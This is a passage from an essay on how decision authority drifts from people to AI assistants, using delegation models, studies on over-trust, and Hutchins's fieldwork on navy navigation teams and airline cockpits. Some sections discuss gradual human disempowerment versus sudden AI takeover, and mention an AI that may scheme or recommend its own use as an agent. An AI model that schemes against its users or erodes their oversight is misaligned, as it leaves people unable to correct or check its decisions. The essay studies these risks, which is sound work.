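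If α is really 0.4, she expects 0.87 and gets 0.46. Had she known, she would have investigated far more and got 0.57. With no assistant, she would have done all the investigating herself and got 0.50, so trusting the assistant too much leaves her worse off than having none. The same mistake does more harm when the assistant is more capable, lowering what she gets by about 0.11 with the strong assistant, compared with about 0.03 with the weak one.

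The model covers a single decision, so the owner cannot find out that she is wrong. In a long series of decisions, she could compare the assistant's choice with her own whenever both had investigated successfully. That would happen in about 14% of decisions with the strong assistant, half as often as with the weak one. In the special case of the model where α is the chance that both prefer the same supplier, she would expect to disagree in one comparison out of ten but would actually disagree in six. An owner who kept a record would probably notice this soon. For misplaced trust to last, something else must also be true. For example, she might not keep a record, or the assistant might do badly only on the kinds of decision that she never investigates.

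### Overload, urgency and the power to refuse

Effective authority can also shift to an assistant who has not improved, if the owner has less attention to give each decision. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a superior with several subordinates. Suppose the bakery owner has four weak assistants working on four separate decisions, and how hard she finds the work depends on her total effort. Her best E for each decision then falls from 0.55 to about 0.14, and each assistant settles 43% of its cases instead of 23%. Someone supervising several AI agents at once is in a similar position. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it.

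Urgency has much the same effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each day the principal spends investigating reduces the profit, so she investigates briefly or not at all. Sharing the returns among several owners can also reduce checking, because each owner gets only part of the benefit of her own effort.

A superior may also know enough to overrule a subordinate on a small matter but choose not to, because she wants him to keep showing initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, although the two would look identical in a record of approvals.

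The right to refuse still gives an owner some power when she can't tell the options apart, as long as she can check evidence. Suppose she knows that one supplier would lose her money but doesn't know which. She can refuse to approve any supplier until the assistant proves that the one it recommends isn't the bad one. Aghion and Tirole mention this only in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for AI systems, because an owner can't bargain this way if she sees only a fluent summary and can't open the price lists behind it.

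The model leaves out setting the goal and framing the options, since the owner already knows she wants a flour supplier, and she and the assistant search the same list. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that draws up the list can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. If so, the 81% in the example is probably too low, since even an owner who investigated every supplier on the list would miss one that the assistant left off.

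### Why a better machine can mean less human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI system to this model. A firm must give the final decision to either a human worker or an AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with a known probability and at no extra cost. The worker has to make an effort to find anything out and prefers a somewhat different option from the firm's.

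Even when the worker has the final say, they make less effort as the AI improves, because its recommendation is a decent fallback. They make even less effort when the AI has the final say, because their findings then matter only if the AI has none. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

Giving the AI the final decision can leave the firm worse off. In the simplest version of the model, suppose the worker's favourite option is worth 0.9 to the firm. Without an AI, the worker always finds an option, and the firm gets 0.90. With an AI that makes the final decision and finds the best option 80% of the time, the worker's effort falls to 0.2 and the firm gets only about 0.84. The firm gains from the AI only if the AI succeeds more than about 89% of the time. The example is extreme, because few workers always find the answer on their own, but it shows why a firm might leave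 the decision with the worker, or even choose a less reliable AI than it could have had. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds on this result and treats the effort people put into verification as the factor that determines whether AI really augments their work.

Dell’Acqua reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which also reports a field experiment with professional recruiters. In the theory, a machine scores a candidate, and the recruiter uses the score to estimate the chance that the candidate is good. She can then follow the machine or do the extra work of finding out for certain. The work is worthwhile only if the remaining chance of a mistake outweighs it, so she checks the doubtful cases and follows the machine on the rest. A more precise machine leaves fewer doubtful cases, so she follows it more often.

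Suppose, for illustration, that half the candidates are good and that checking costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth. Dell'Acqua's formulas then give these results.

| How often the machine alone is right | Candidates the recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 82% | 39% | 4.3% |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2% |

The moderately good machine produces the worst decisions, because it is accurate enough that the recruiter stops checking it, even though it still makes enough mistakes to lower the quality of the decisions. Dell'Acqua assumes that checking always reveals the truth. If it didn't, decisions made with a poor machine would be less accurate than they are in this model, but accuracy could still dip as the machine improved.

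The recruiter gains from every improvement in the machine, because she saves more effort than she loses in accuracy. But a firm that cares about accuracy and doesn't bear her effort would be worse off with the middle machine. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) centres its model on this conflict, which arises there without anyone having a bias or a mistaken belief. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. By the paper's formulas, a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors and finds the task moderately tiring gains about 1.1 units per task by delegating without checking, while the institution loses about 1.85.

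Huang and colleagues also find that a worker's best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing, because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to check can therefore make opposite choices. In this model, AI benefits people who check well but may make people who check badly less valuable to their employers.

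### Matching ability, authority, control and responsibility

Engineers have treated the problem as one of design. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues examine how human control over machines relates to ability, authority, responsibility, autonomy and accountability. This approach follows the rule that ability, authority, control and responsibility should match. Nobody should have authority to do what they are unable to do, including when they have the skill but lack the time or the right tools. Nobody should be responsible for more than their ability and authority cover, and whoever has more control should also bear more responsibility. A partly automated car can break this rule in several ways.

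| Mismatch | What it looks like in the car |
|---|---|
| Authority without ability | The driver may override the emergency braking, but has no time to judge whether she should |
| Ability without authority | The car detects that the driver has fallen asleep, but its design allows it only to sound a warning |
| Responsibility without ability | A court blames the driver for a manoeuvre that she could neither foresee nor stop |
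| Control without responsibility | The car does all the steering, and the driver answers for everything that happens |
| Mistaken beliefs about control | The driver thinks the car is steering, the software is set to leave the steering to her, and the car drifts out of its lane |

Some mismatches are deliberate. For example, the law may require designers to let a driver override the brakes even in an emergency that she is too slow to handle. A car can avoid the last mismatch by giving up control only after it detects the driver's hands on the wheel.

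Authority drift is a mismatch in which ability and control have moved to the machine while authority and responsibility have stayed with the person. Zheng and colleagues note in their work on AI in science that a person whose approval has become a formality may still be blamed for outcomes she had no real means of controlling. The matching rule helps identify this mismatch but doesn't explain how it arises. Aghion and Tirole's model explains it as a gradual process, in which each improvement in the machine gives the person a reason to check a little less.

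A firm could restore the match between formal authority and ability in two ways, but the economic models suggest that both have drawbacks. It could give the machine formal authority, but in Athey and colleagues' model the worker would then make even less effort, when somebody still needs to catch the machine's remaining mistakes. Or it could restore the person's ability by giving her more time, better evidence and fewer decisions, and lose some of the savings that made the machine attractive.

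### The pressure of competition

So far the person has been free to check as much as she likes. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition removes much of that freedom. The essay is a response to a proposal to keep AI safe by building only "tools", which give information and leave all action to people. Google Maps was one of the proposal's original examples.

Part of Gwern's argument is that when one step of a process gets faster, the remaining steps take up more of the total time. If a human check accounts for half the time a trading program takes to act, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed. Suppose a bank's software and its loan officer each need five minutes for an application. Once the software takes ten seconds, the officer accounts for about 97% of the time, and the bank has a strong reason to shorten her part.

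The more accurate party can also end up deciding. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from several moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip. The human contribution shrank mostly to preparing openings.

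Gwern also argues that systems able to act will become more intelligent than pure tools, because they can choose which data to gather and how to use their computing time. *Tools want to become agents* argues that even a tool may recommend that it be used as an agent. If its task is to find the best plan for its owner, and the AI is her most effective resource, the best plan may be to put the AI to work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, says that companies are building agents because their users want them.

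Competition makes it harder for the bakery owner to spare attention, so she checks less even if α and e stay the same. The chess example favours Gwern's argument, however, because a game has a clear result within hours and players soon learn whether the human is helping. In a business whose mistakes take ten years to appear, such as lending or building, a firm that stops checking may beat its careful rivals long before anyone knows whether its decisions were good. Competition would then remove the human check whether or not it was useful. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change or stop it in places, but expects the pressure to remain.

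Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument to whole societies, contrasting a gradual loss of human influence with a sudden takeover by AI. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because people could vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems needed human work and thought to function. As AI replaces that work, people lose the influence it gave them, which no law had granted. An organisation that keeps people in charge of its decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. Changes in one area also strengthen those in others, as when economic power shapes politics. 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, stresses that this could happen even if no AI system sought power.

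So making each AI system loyal to its user would not be enough to protect the public. An AI might be perfectly aligned with the firm that runs it (α = 1) while the firm's interests diverge from the public's. The public would then lose even though each handover made sense for the firm that made it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the risk worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked conflict, organised resistance and changes of course. People also respond to what they expect AI to do, so a backlash could begin before they lose control.

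The criticism is fair, and the economic model supports part of it. An owner who lowers her estimate of α from 0.9 to 0.4 raises her effort more than fourfold, and the assistant's share of decisions falls from 81% to 36%. But she can do this only if she is still able to investigate. A public that regained its formal rights over banks or ministries might find that few people still knew how to run them. Neither paper measures how strong the reinforcing and correcting forces are, so the disagreement is mainly about which to expect.

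### When deferring is sensible

The obvious reply is that people have always relied on those who know more. A patient who takes her doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her life, and an owner with an excellent assistant would be foolish to repeat all its work. In response to Dell'Acqua's findings, Collins asks in *Human-AI collaboration* whether it is better for the human to be asleep.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner often benefits when decisions drift to the assistant. When she is right about α, losing 81% of decisions to the assistant raises her payoff from 0.60 to 0.87, and making her check as much as before would waste her time. If she also understood what was happening, this would in effect be open delegation. Whether drift helps or harms her therefore depends on whether her trust is accurate and stays accurate.

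The owner can't judge how far to trust the assistant from its good intentions alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still act in ways their users don't want. In the model, the owner loses the same amount when α is 0.4 whether the software is scheming or its maker misunderstood what bakers need. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a model of how much authority an organisation should give an AI, bases trust mainly on outside validation rather than on the system's reported confidence. For the bakery owner, this would mean having somebody test a sample of the assistant's recommendations, including some she had no reason to doubt.

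The reply also depends on the owner being able to take the decision back if she had to. Aghion and Tirole observe that superiors become better at monitoring with experience. Superiors probably also get worse without practice. Suppose that years of disuse have made investigating twice as hard for her, and then the assistant stops working. Alone, she would once have had a payoff of 0.50, but now she gets only 0.25. Her day-to-day results would not have warned her, because the assistant had been doing well until then. The original model does not include this loss of skill, but it is probably the best reason for her to stay in practice even when the assistant deserves her trust.

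### Conditions that evidence can test

Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest asking people, looking at whose interests decisions serve, seeing whom others in the organisation try to win over, and counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The last measure needs care, because subordinates may not propose what they expect a superior to reject.

With AI, a fall in overrides is also hard to interpret. In the example with an accurate α, the owner overrules the weak assistant in almost 3% of decisions and the strong one in about 1.4%, but overrides could fall by the same amount because the machine's proposals suited her better. A researcher therefore has to record how often people overrule the machine, how often they look for themselves, and what they do when a proposal is wrong. With those records, the models' predictions could be tested.

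1. When a machine becomes better informed and nobody's rights change, people investigate fewer cases themselves and accept more proposals. If they went on checking as much as before, this would count against the central mechanism.
2. When checking becomes more expensive, because people have less time or more systems to supervise, they accept more proposals even though the machine is no better.
3. Checking depends on how reliable and well aligned people believe the machine to be. If it gets worse without their knowing, they go on accepting its proposals for some time.
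4. People keep more of the decision where doing nothing is safe, or where they can demand evidence and verify it. Giving someone a veto without either of these changes little.
5. People check less when they bear the cost of checking and somebody else bears the cost of the errors. Rewarding them for errors they catch brings some of the checking back.
6. If disuse makes checking harder, people who lose a machine after relying on it for a long time do worse than they did before they had it.

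The models differ on how quickly decisions shift to the better-informed party. In Aghion and Tirole's example, the owner's effort falls smoothly as the assistant improves, so repeated measurements should show a gradual decline. Huang and colleagues predict that a worker will do a task by hand until some threshold and then delegate all of it. In either case, Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, expects the shift to precede any formal change, with titles, committees and sign-offs remaining in human hands. An organisation has some chance of noticing a gradual shift in its own records, but a sudden one could happen between two annual reviews.

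## Field studies of ship navigation teams

In the bakery model, one owner deals with one assistant. On the bridge of a large ship, up to ten people and their instruments share the work of finding the ship's position, and an officer who takes no part in the calculation decides where the ship goes. Hutchins recorded such teams aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. His records are detailed enough to follow single sightings from the instrument to the chart, so they show how work moves from one part of a system to another.

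### How Hutchins came to study a team

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins traces his research on navigation teams to a day in November 1980. He had spent most of a week on a Navy ship studying what its steam plant operators knew, and he went up to the navigation bridge for the last few hours. He noted all 61 engine and helm commands in the final 75 minutes, but the navigation team interested him more. By 1984 he was free to choose his research topic at the Navy's personnel research centre in San Diego, and he went back to sea to study navigators.

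*Learning from Error*, by Seifert and Hutchins, describes their records. They watched real operations, not simulations, and took notes every time. They also made long audio recordings aboard two ships and both audio and video recordings aboard a third. The conversations in Hutchins's book are transcripts of audio recordings, with invented names for the sailors and for the main ship, a helicopter carrier he calls the *Palau*. Hutchins had years of experience as an ocean navigator, so he could follow what he heard.

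Hutchins planned to study how individuals think at work, but after his first period at sea he concluded that he had to treat the whole team as his unit of analysis. No member of the team followed everything, and much of the calculation took place on charts and instruments. He compared this with navigation in Micronesia, where a navigator travels between islands without a chart and judges progress by how a neighbouring island seems to move against the stars. Both methods solve the same problem. A researcher could learn a good deal about the Micronesian method from one expert, but even the most senior navigator on the *Palau* worked mainly from what other people had written down.

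### One position fix

One person can navigate alone on the open sea. Near land, the Navy requires a new position every few minutes, which may be more than one person can manage, and a team takes over. Charles Bazerman describes the team's routine in *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book by Keller, Bazerman and Latour. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, another review of the book, Shalizi describes how the routine begins and ends.

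1. The quartermaster of the watch, who is in charge of the work, picks three landmarks on shore that the chart also shows.
2. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight the landmarks through a telescopic sight called an alidade. They read the direction of each landmark from a compass scale.
3. They report these bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in the log and repeats them aloud. Another sailor measures the depth of the water.
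4. The plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing on the chart as a line through its landmark. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, and the ship is somewhere inside it.
5. From that point, the team extends a line along the ship's heading, using its planned speed, to estimate where it will be at the next fix. Sailors call this dead reckoning.
6. About three minutes later, they begin again.

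The three-minute interval also makes speed easier to calculate. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, navigators can divide the number of yards covered in that time by 100 to get the speed in knots. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes is travelling at about 15 knots.

| Decision | Who holds it as the ship enters harbour |
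|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People outside the bridge, who order the ship to its destination |
| Framing the options | The plotter, whose chart shows where the ship is and where it is heading |
| Choosing | The conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements |
| Carrying out | The helmsman and the engine crew |
| Checking or stopping | The plotter for the bearings, the captain for everything |

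Bazerman writes that the navigator and an assistant gave orders to the helmsman. Seifert and Hutchins, who were aboard, write that the team supported the conning officer's decisions. Their account is probably the better guide to who was in command.

Latour points out in his review that the engineers and cartographers who made the charts had also put some of the sailors' landmarks on Point Loma, at the entrance to San Diego harbour, so the sailors were not simply comparing a chart with the world. Some of the framing had taken place ashore, long before the voyage.

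The conning officer may order any course, but he relies on others to calculate where each would lead. In an example from Seifert and Hutchins, the ship was west of the harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a novice navigator how far west it could go and still be back at 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the entrance.

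Suppose the ship was ten miles out at noon, making ten knots. It would reach the novice's mark, 40 miles out, at three o'clock and get back at seven, three hours late. To be back at four, it would have to turn at half past one, 25 miles out. A more experienced quartermaster was watching and objected. The person who asked had set the goal and kept the right to choose, but without the quartermaster's objection he could have chosen a course that defeated his purpose.

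### Rank and overlapping knowledge

Entering a harbour safely involves nested goals. The ship has to stay in the channel, so someone must know its position, which takes three good bearings. For each bearing, a sailor has to find the right tower and read a scale at the right moment. In a passage that Latour quotes, Hutchins suggests that when goals are nested, a hierarchy can spread people's attention over them. The sailor can think about the tower without needing to know why it matters, while the plotter thinks about the position and the conning officer about the channel.

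Shalizi notes that people who depend on others' results generally outrank those who supply them. Seifert and Hutchins explain that careers follow the same path, with novices taking readings before they move on to processing them. A plotter who receives a suspicious bearing has therefore already done the job that produced it. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, senior team members can check results with very little effort because they already know the work and are within earshot, an advantage the bakery owner lacked.

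Rank and knowledge did not always go together on the *Palau*. Bazerman repeats a chief petty officer's opinion of a Marine major who outranked him but knew few words for the phases of the moon. The chief predicted that "on a gibbous moon he'll be dead", because the phase matters in a night landing.

Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly many errors in the teams' work, but the members caught and corrected virtually all of them, so few were evident in the finished positions. They argue that to catch an error, a person needs to see or hear some sign of it, know what the right result would look like, be paying attention and have a suitable point of view.

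A third landmark helps the plotter notice a wrong bearing, because the error enlarges the triangle formed by the three lines. With only two landmarks, the lines still cross unless they are parallel, so the wrong position looks normal. The plotter is also better placed to notice errors than the sailor at the alidade, who can read out a bearing as three digits without considering which way it points. Seifert and Hutchins suggested an inexpensive improvement, showing the full circle of directions at the alidade instead of a small part of it, so that the sailor would be more likely to notice an implausible number.

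Nobody seems to have designed the match between careers and the flow of information. Catching other people's errors also depends on having attention to spare, and people who are tired or hurried by a heavy workload make more errors and notice fewer of other people's. Some ships therefore appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches how well the others do the calculations. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, so the team may make more errors, but it should also catch more of them.

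A mariner writing in the gCaptain forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* recognised Hutchins's account from the Navy bridges he knew between 1972 and 1987. He added that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted its position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a backup. A second plot is most useful if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. This fits Hutchins's conclusion, from computer simulations of groups, that more communication is not always better. Shalizi thinks the simulations add nothing to the book's argument, but the case for an independent plot is strong enough without them.

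### Losing the gyrocompass

An engineering breakdown disabled the *Palau*'s gyrocompass as the ship was entering harbour. Hutchins (1991) analysed the team's response in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* and again in the book.

A gyrocompass uses a spinning wheel to find true north, and it supplies the scale on the alidades. While it works, the sailor reads off a true bearing that the plotter can draw at once. Without it, the alidade gives only a relative bearing, which is the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To turn that into a true bearing, the navigators also need the ship's heading, and they have to take it from the magnetic compass, which needs two corrections. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world. Deviation is the error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and it changes with the heading. So

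true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing,

with easterly corrections added and westerly ones subtracted.

*Compass Conversions*, a chapter of a US navigation handbook, gives a practice problem in which a ship is on a true course of 215° and the variation is 7° west. Suppose the ship's magnetic compass reads 220°, the deviation is 2° east and a lighthouse lies 80° to the right of the bow. The true bearing of the lighthouse is then 220 + 2 − 7 + 80 = 295°. Each landmark takes three sums, so a full fix from three landmarks takes nine. The navigation team had needed none of these sums a few minutes earlier, and it still had to take fixes at the same interval in confined waters.

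The team could do the sums more quickly. One person could work out the ship's true heading, 215°, and then add each relative bearing to it. This takes five sums instead of nine, as long as the heading doesn't change between sightings. Somebody could prepare the heading while others were sighting the landmarks, or the recorder could do part of each sum and pass the rest to the plotter. The team therefore had to find both an order for the sums and a way to divide them, and some combinations are much easier on people's memories than others.

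According to Hutchins, the team searched rather chaotically through both kinds of alternative before settling into a new, stable way of working. In retrospect, the result looked like the work of a good designer. The members had consciously thought out some of it, but Hutchins argues that the division of mental work arose without reflection, as each person adapted to the apparent demands of his own part of the task. In his account, the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did, though they may have recognised and learned it afterwards.

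Suppose the recorder falls behind and calls out an unfinished sum. The plotter needs the answer to draw his line, so he finishes it. When the next sum also arrives unfinished, he completes that one too, and the recorder, seeing that the plotter can cope, stops trying to finish them. After a few rounds the two have a settled division of labour, though each would probably say that he had only been keeping up. This is possible only because the plotter knows how to do the recorder's job, so the overlap that helps the team catch errors also helps it reorganise.

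This is probably the best-documented case of people reallocating work without anyone deciding to, because Hutchins had recordings from before, during and after the change. Researchers usually arrive once a new arrangement has become normal, when those involved may misremember it as planned.

However, tasks moved while command stayed where it was. The conning officer still decided where the ship went, the plotter still told him where it was, and nobody's judgement replaced anybody else's, so this was not authority drift. But the case shows that a group can reorganise itself through small adjustments that no member sees as a whole, and authority might move in the same way.

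On the *Palau*, though, an arrangement that produced wrong sums would have led to large triangles within minutes, and the team would have had to change it. A gradual change in whose judgement counts may show no bad results for years.

### What the reviewers objected to

Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admired the fieldwork but thought that *Cognition in the Wild* was really two books, the second an attempt to extend cognitive science into social life. He argued that removing all the talk of cognition and computation would not harm the description of what the navigators do. Sociologists already had explanations of how people with different duties coordinate their actions. Talcott Parsons, for example, had pointed to shared rules and norms, and Harold Garfinkel to the way people make their actions observable to one another.

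This is fair for much of the book. The recorder repeats each bearing aloud so the plotter can hear it, and calling this a computation adds little. But the gyrocompass case is harder to describe in Button's way. Hutchins claims that the team reached an efficient arrangement before anyone in it knew. To support that claim, he needs an account of the sums that doesn't depend on what the sailors thought they were doing. The account has to include the possible orders of doing the sums and how much work each order takes.

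Button also accused Hutchins of keeping what Button saw as the main mistake of cognitive science, treating the mind as a computer. Hutchins has a good answer in the book, where he says he makes no special commitment about the computations inside a person's head. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he recalls his argument that cognitive science made a "fundamental category error" by mistaking what a person achieves with other people and tools for a property of the person alone. On this view, a computer is a reasonable model of the navigation team but a poor model of the individual navigator.

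Bazerman found the account persuasive, though not new to people who already studied thinking in its setting. He also asked why each member of the team accepts a narrow role that somebody else defined and performs it whatever his mood or his opinion of his colleagues, a question the account leaves open. Military discipline does not fully explain this, because similar teams navigate merchant ships and yachts. Hutchins partly answers the question in a passage that Latour quotes, where he says that the sailors consent to have others constrain what they do.

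Everyone on the *Palau* presumably wanted to keep the ship from running aground (in Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was close to 1), so the recordings show how a team pursues a shared goal but little about whose goal would prevail if the members disagreed. For the question of who decides, this limitation matters more than Button's objection.

Shalizi pointed out that Hutchins had checked his findings on only one task aboard a couple of ships, which limits how far anyone can generalise from the study. Shalizi also thought that most of the findings were common sense, but the gyrocompass case isn't, because most people would assume that somebody had worked out the new arrangement.

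Like other critics of group minds, Shalizi objected that the chart represents the ship's position for the quartermaster, not for the ship. The gyrocompass case doesn't refute him, because a division of labour that nobody has in mind isn't necessarily the ship's thought.

### Bridges with electronic charts

The magnetic compass that the *Palau*'s navigators fell back on was already only a backup on many large ships. Newer equipment has since replaced much of the rest of the routine. A satellite receiver continuously updates the ship's position on an electronic chart, so nobody has to pick landmarks, sight them, report them or draw lines. One officer can immediately see the position that a team used to take three minutes to find.

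Lützhöft and Dekker argue in *On Your Watch* that automated bridge equipment changes the crew's task, creates new ways for things to go wrong, and delays both the consequences of an error and the chance to notice it. They support this with the events that led to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*.

Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for catching an error help explain the delay. Three plotted bearings form a triangle that grows when something is wrong, but a single position on a screen gives no such sign. The officer has never done the receiver's job, so he doesn't know its typical mistakes the way a plotter who once took bearings knows a bearing taker's. There is also less talk to overhear. He can still compare the display with the radar or a buoy, but he has to think of doing so, whereas the old routine made the plotter compare three bearings at every fix. The officer has the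 same formal authority over the ship as before, but the equipment now does most of the framing.

Some of the old team's resilience may also have come from people being in the same room. Hutchins later digitised and reanalysed his videos, as he explains in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*. He hypothesised that the team could adapt to disturbances partly because of how the navigators used their bodies in the work. If so, sailors who can see where a colleague is looking or pointing have information they couldn't get from a log or over a telephone line.

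*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) applies Hutchins's approach to remote work with AI. It also draws on research into implicit coordination, in which team members anticipate one another's needs without being asked. The sailors on the *Palau* could do this because they had held one another's posts and could hear one another work. An operator who supervises a ship's software from shore has neither advantage, so the software would have to show what it is doing in some other way.

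*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a research review, concludes that putting these ideas into practice is still the field's main challenge. It recommends keeping the operator actively involved in combining information, and warns against splitting the work into fragments that isolate people. It also calls for measuring how teams work in real time by mapping them as networks.

Such maps would probably show when an operator was no longer receiving or passing on information, but not who decides. Researchers could find that out by putting a wrong position on the display during a simulated harbour approach and recording who notices it, how long that takes and whether the ship changes course.

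## Field studies of airline cockpits

After his work on Navy ships, Hutchins studied airline crews, who work with instruments and, in newer aircraft, computers that can fly most of a route. An airline crew is much smaller than the navigation team on the *Palau*, so fewer people can notice a mistake.

Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, took the whole cockpit as his unit of analysis. He drew on airline manuals, recordings of crews in simulators and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit, and he held a commercial pilot's certificate. His example is how crews work out a set of speeds before every landing and then act on them at the right moments. Pilots call this task a "killer" item because leaving it out can cause a fatal accident, though Hutchins never saw a crew do so.

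### Landing at 122,000 pounds

A wing shaped for fast flight gives too little lift at low speed, so before landing, pilots extend slats from its front edge and flaps from its rear edge. Each setting has a minimum speed, below which the aircraft gets close to a stall, where the wing no longer holds it up. Pilots can't extend everything early, because fast air strains the flaps. They have to match each setting to the speed fairly precisely, and the right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

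Hutchins follows the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies the aircraft, while the other talks to air traffic control, operates the systems and reads the checklists.

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a panel. It shows 121,600 pounds, so she opens a booklet of speed cards at the page for 122,000.
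2. She puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of an airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots.
3. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears 227, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", which means slats but no flaps. The other pilot checks that the speed is suitable and moves the handle to the matching label. They extend the flaps in the same way as the speed falls further.
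4. On the final approach, each pilot compares the markers with those on the other dial and with the card, and confirms aloud that they agree.
5. At 500 feet, the pilot who isn't flying calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down". The aircraft is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute. She also calls out any difference of more than five knots from the target speed.

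| Marker | What it means at this weight |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | Slowest safe speed with slats and flaps in |
| 177 knots | Slowest safe speed with slats out and no flaps |
| 152 knots | Slowest safe speed with flaps at 15 degrees |
| 128 knots | Landing speed with flaps at 40 degrees |

### Whose memory the markers change

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, as most people would. With the markers, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to one of them, instead of remembering the number 227, reading the number under the needle and comparing the two. Her memory for speeds is no better, and she may need it less. Hutchins describes the markers as "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

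The pilot still has to remember what each marker is for, because the dial doesn't show it. But the markers' positions now record the numbers, and an interruption is much less likely to disturb the markers than her memory. The crew can also do this work during a quiet part of the flight and use the result in a busy one. Otto's notebook enlarged his own memory, if Clark and Chalmers are right, but the memory in the cockpit doesn't belong to either pilot.

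The same reasoning applies to the aircraft's speed. The pilots and their instruments together hold the target speed, but the pilots mostly don't choose it. Air traffic control often assigns a speed, a rule limits aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and whoever compiled the speed cards fixed the landing speed for each weight. The crew chooses between two final flap settings, which changes the landing speed by four knots. The captain has the formal authority to fly faster or slower than the card specifies, but on an ordinary approach the crew follows the card. This arrangement is sensible because pilots shouldn't have to estimate stall speeds during the descent.

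Using the correct weight is very important because the pilots' cross-checks may not reveal an error. If a plane weighs 122,000 pounds and the pilot opens the booklet at 102,000 by mistake, the card will give too low a landing speed. The speed a wing needs rises with the square root of the weight, so the card would show about 128 × √(102/122) = 117 knots, which is 11 too slow. Both pilots would set 117, find that their markers agreed with the other dial and the card, and call out the speed as right. They could still notice the mistake, because the card shows its weight and usually stands a few inches below the panel that shows the real one. An experienced pilot might also think that 117 looked low.

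Even the weight shown on the panel may come partly from people outside the cockpit. *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* (Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues, 2019) examines a cockpit in which gauges measured the fuel, but flight dispatchers supplied the weight of everything else. Comparing the card with the panel would not reveal a dispatcher's mistake.

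### How information reaches both pilots

*Distributed cognition in an airline cockpit* (Hutchins and Klausen, 1996) traces how information moves through a crew. The paper came out of a research project on what pilots know about automatic flight and how they use it, which is described on UC San Diego's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* page. It analyses a recording of three airline pilots in a simulator asking air traffic control for permission to climb. The whole crew heard the controller's answer by radio. One pilot read it back so the controller could check that the pilot had understood, and the crew set the new altitude in a window on the instrument panel.

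The altitude was now recorded in several places, including the pilots' memories and the altitude window, and anyone who noticed a difference between two copies had found an error. Hutchins and Klausen stressed that how each pilot interprets a situation depends on what he can see and hear. A pilot busy with another radio call, for example, has no memory of the altitude to compare with the other copies.

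One airline had already made deliberate use of this. Hutchins's *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* describes a procedure the airline introduced in the late 1980s because its aircraft were too often leaving their assigned altitudes. One pilot sets the new altitude, announces it and keeps pointing at the altitude window until the other has read the number aloud. Without adding equipment, the airline made sure that both pilots processed the number, which by Hutchins's count gave them eight opportunities to notice an error instead of four.

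Cockpit designers can also remove such opportunities without meaning to. In one older jet, the wheel that trims the aircraft made a noise as it turned, so each pilot could hear the other adjusting it. In some newer cockpits, each pilot types instructions into a separate keyboard unit that is hard to see from the other seat, and captains have complained that they cannot supervise what their first officers enter.

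Rank affects checking as well. The captain is in command whichever pilot is flying. Werfelman (2018), in *Role Playing*, reports an Australian study in which crews seemed to perform worse when the captain flew. The researchers suggested that workload and differences in expertise and status all contributed. When the captain flies, the first officer has to correct a superior, and a junior pilot may wait to be sure before speaking, so two pilots who can see the same wrong number don't quite provide two checks.

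### Cockpits that forget

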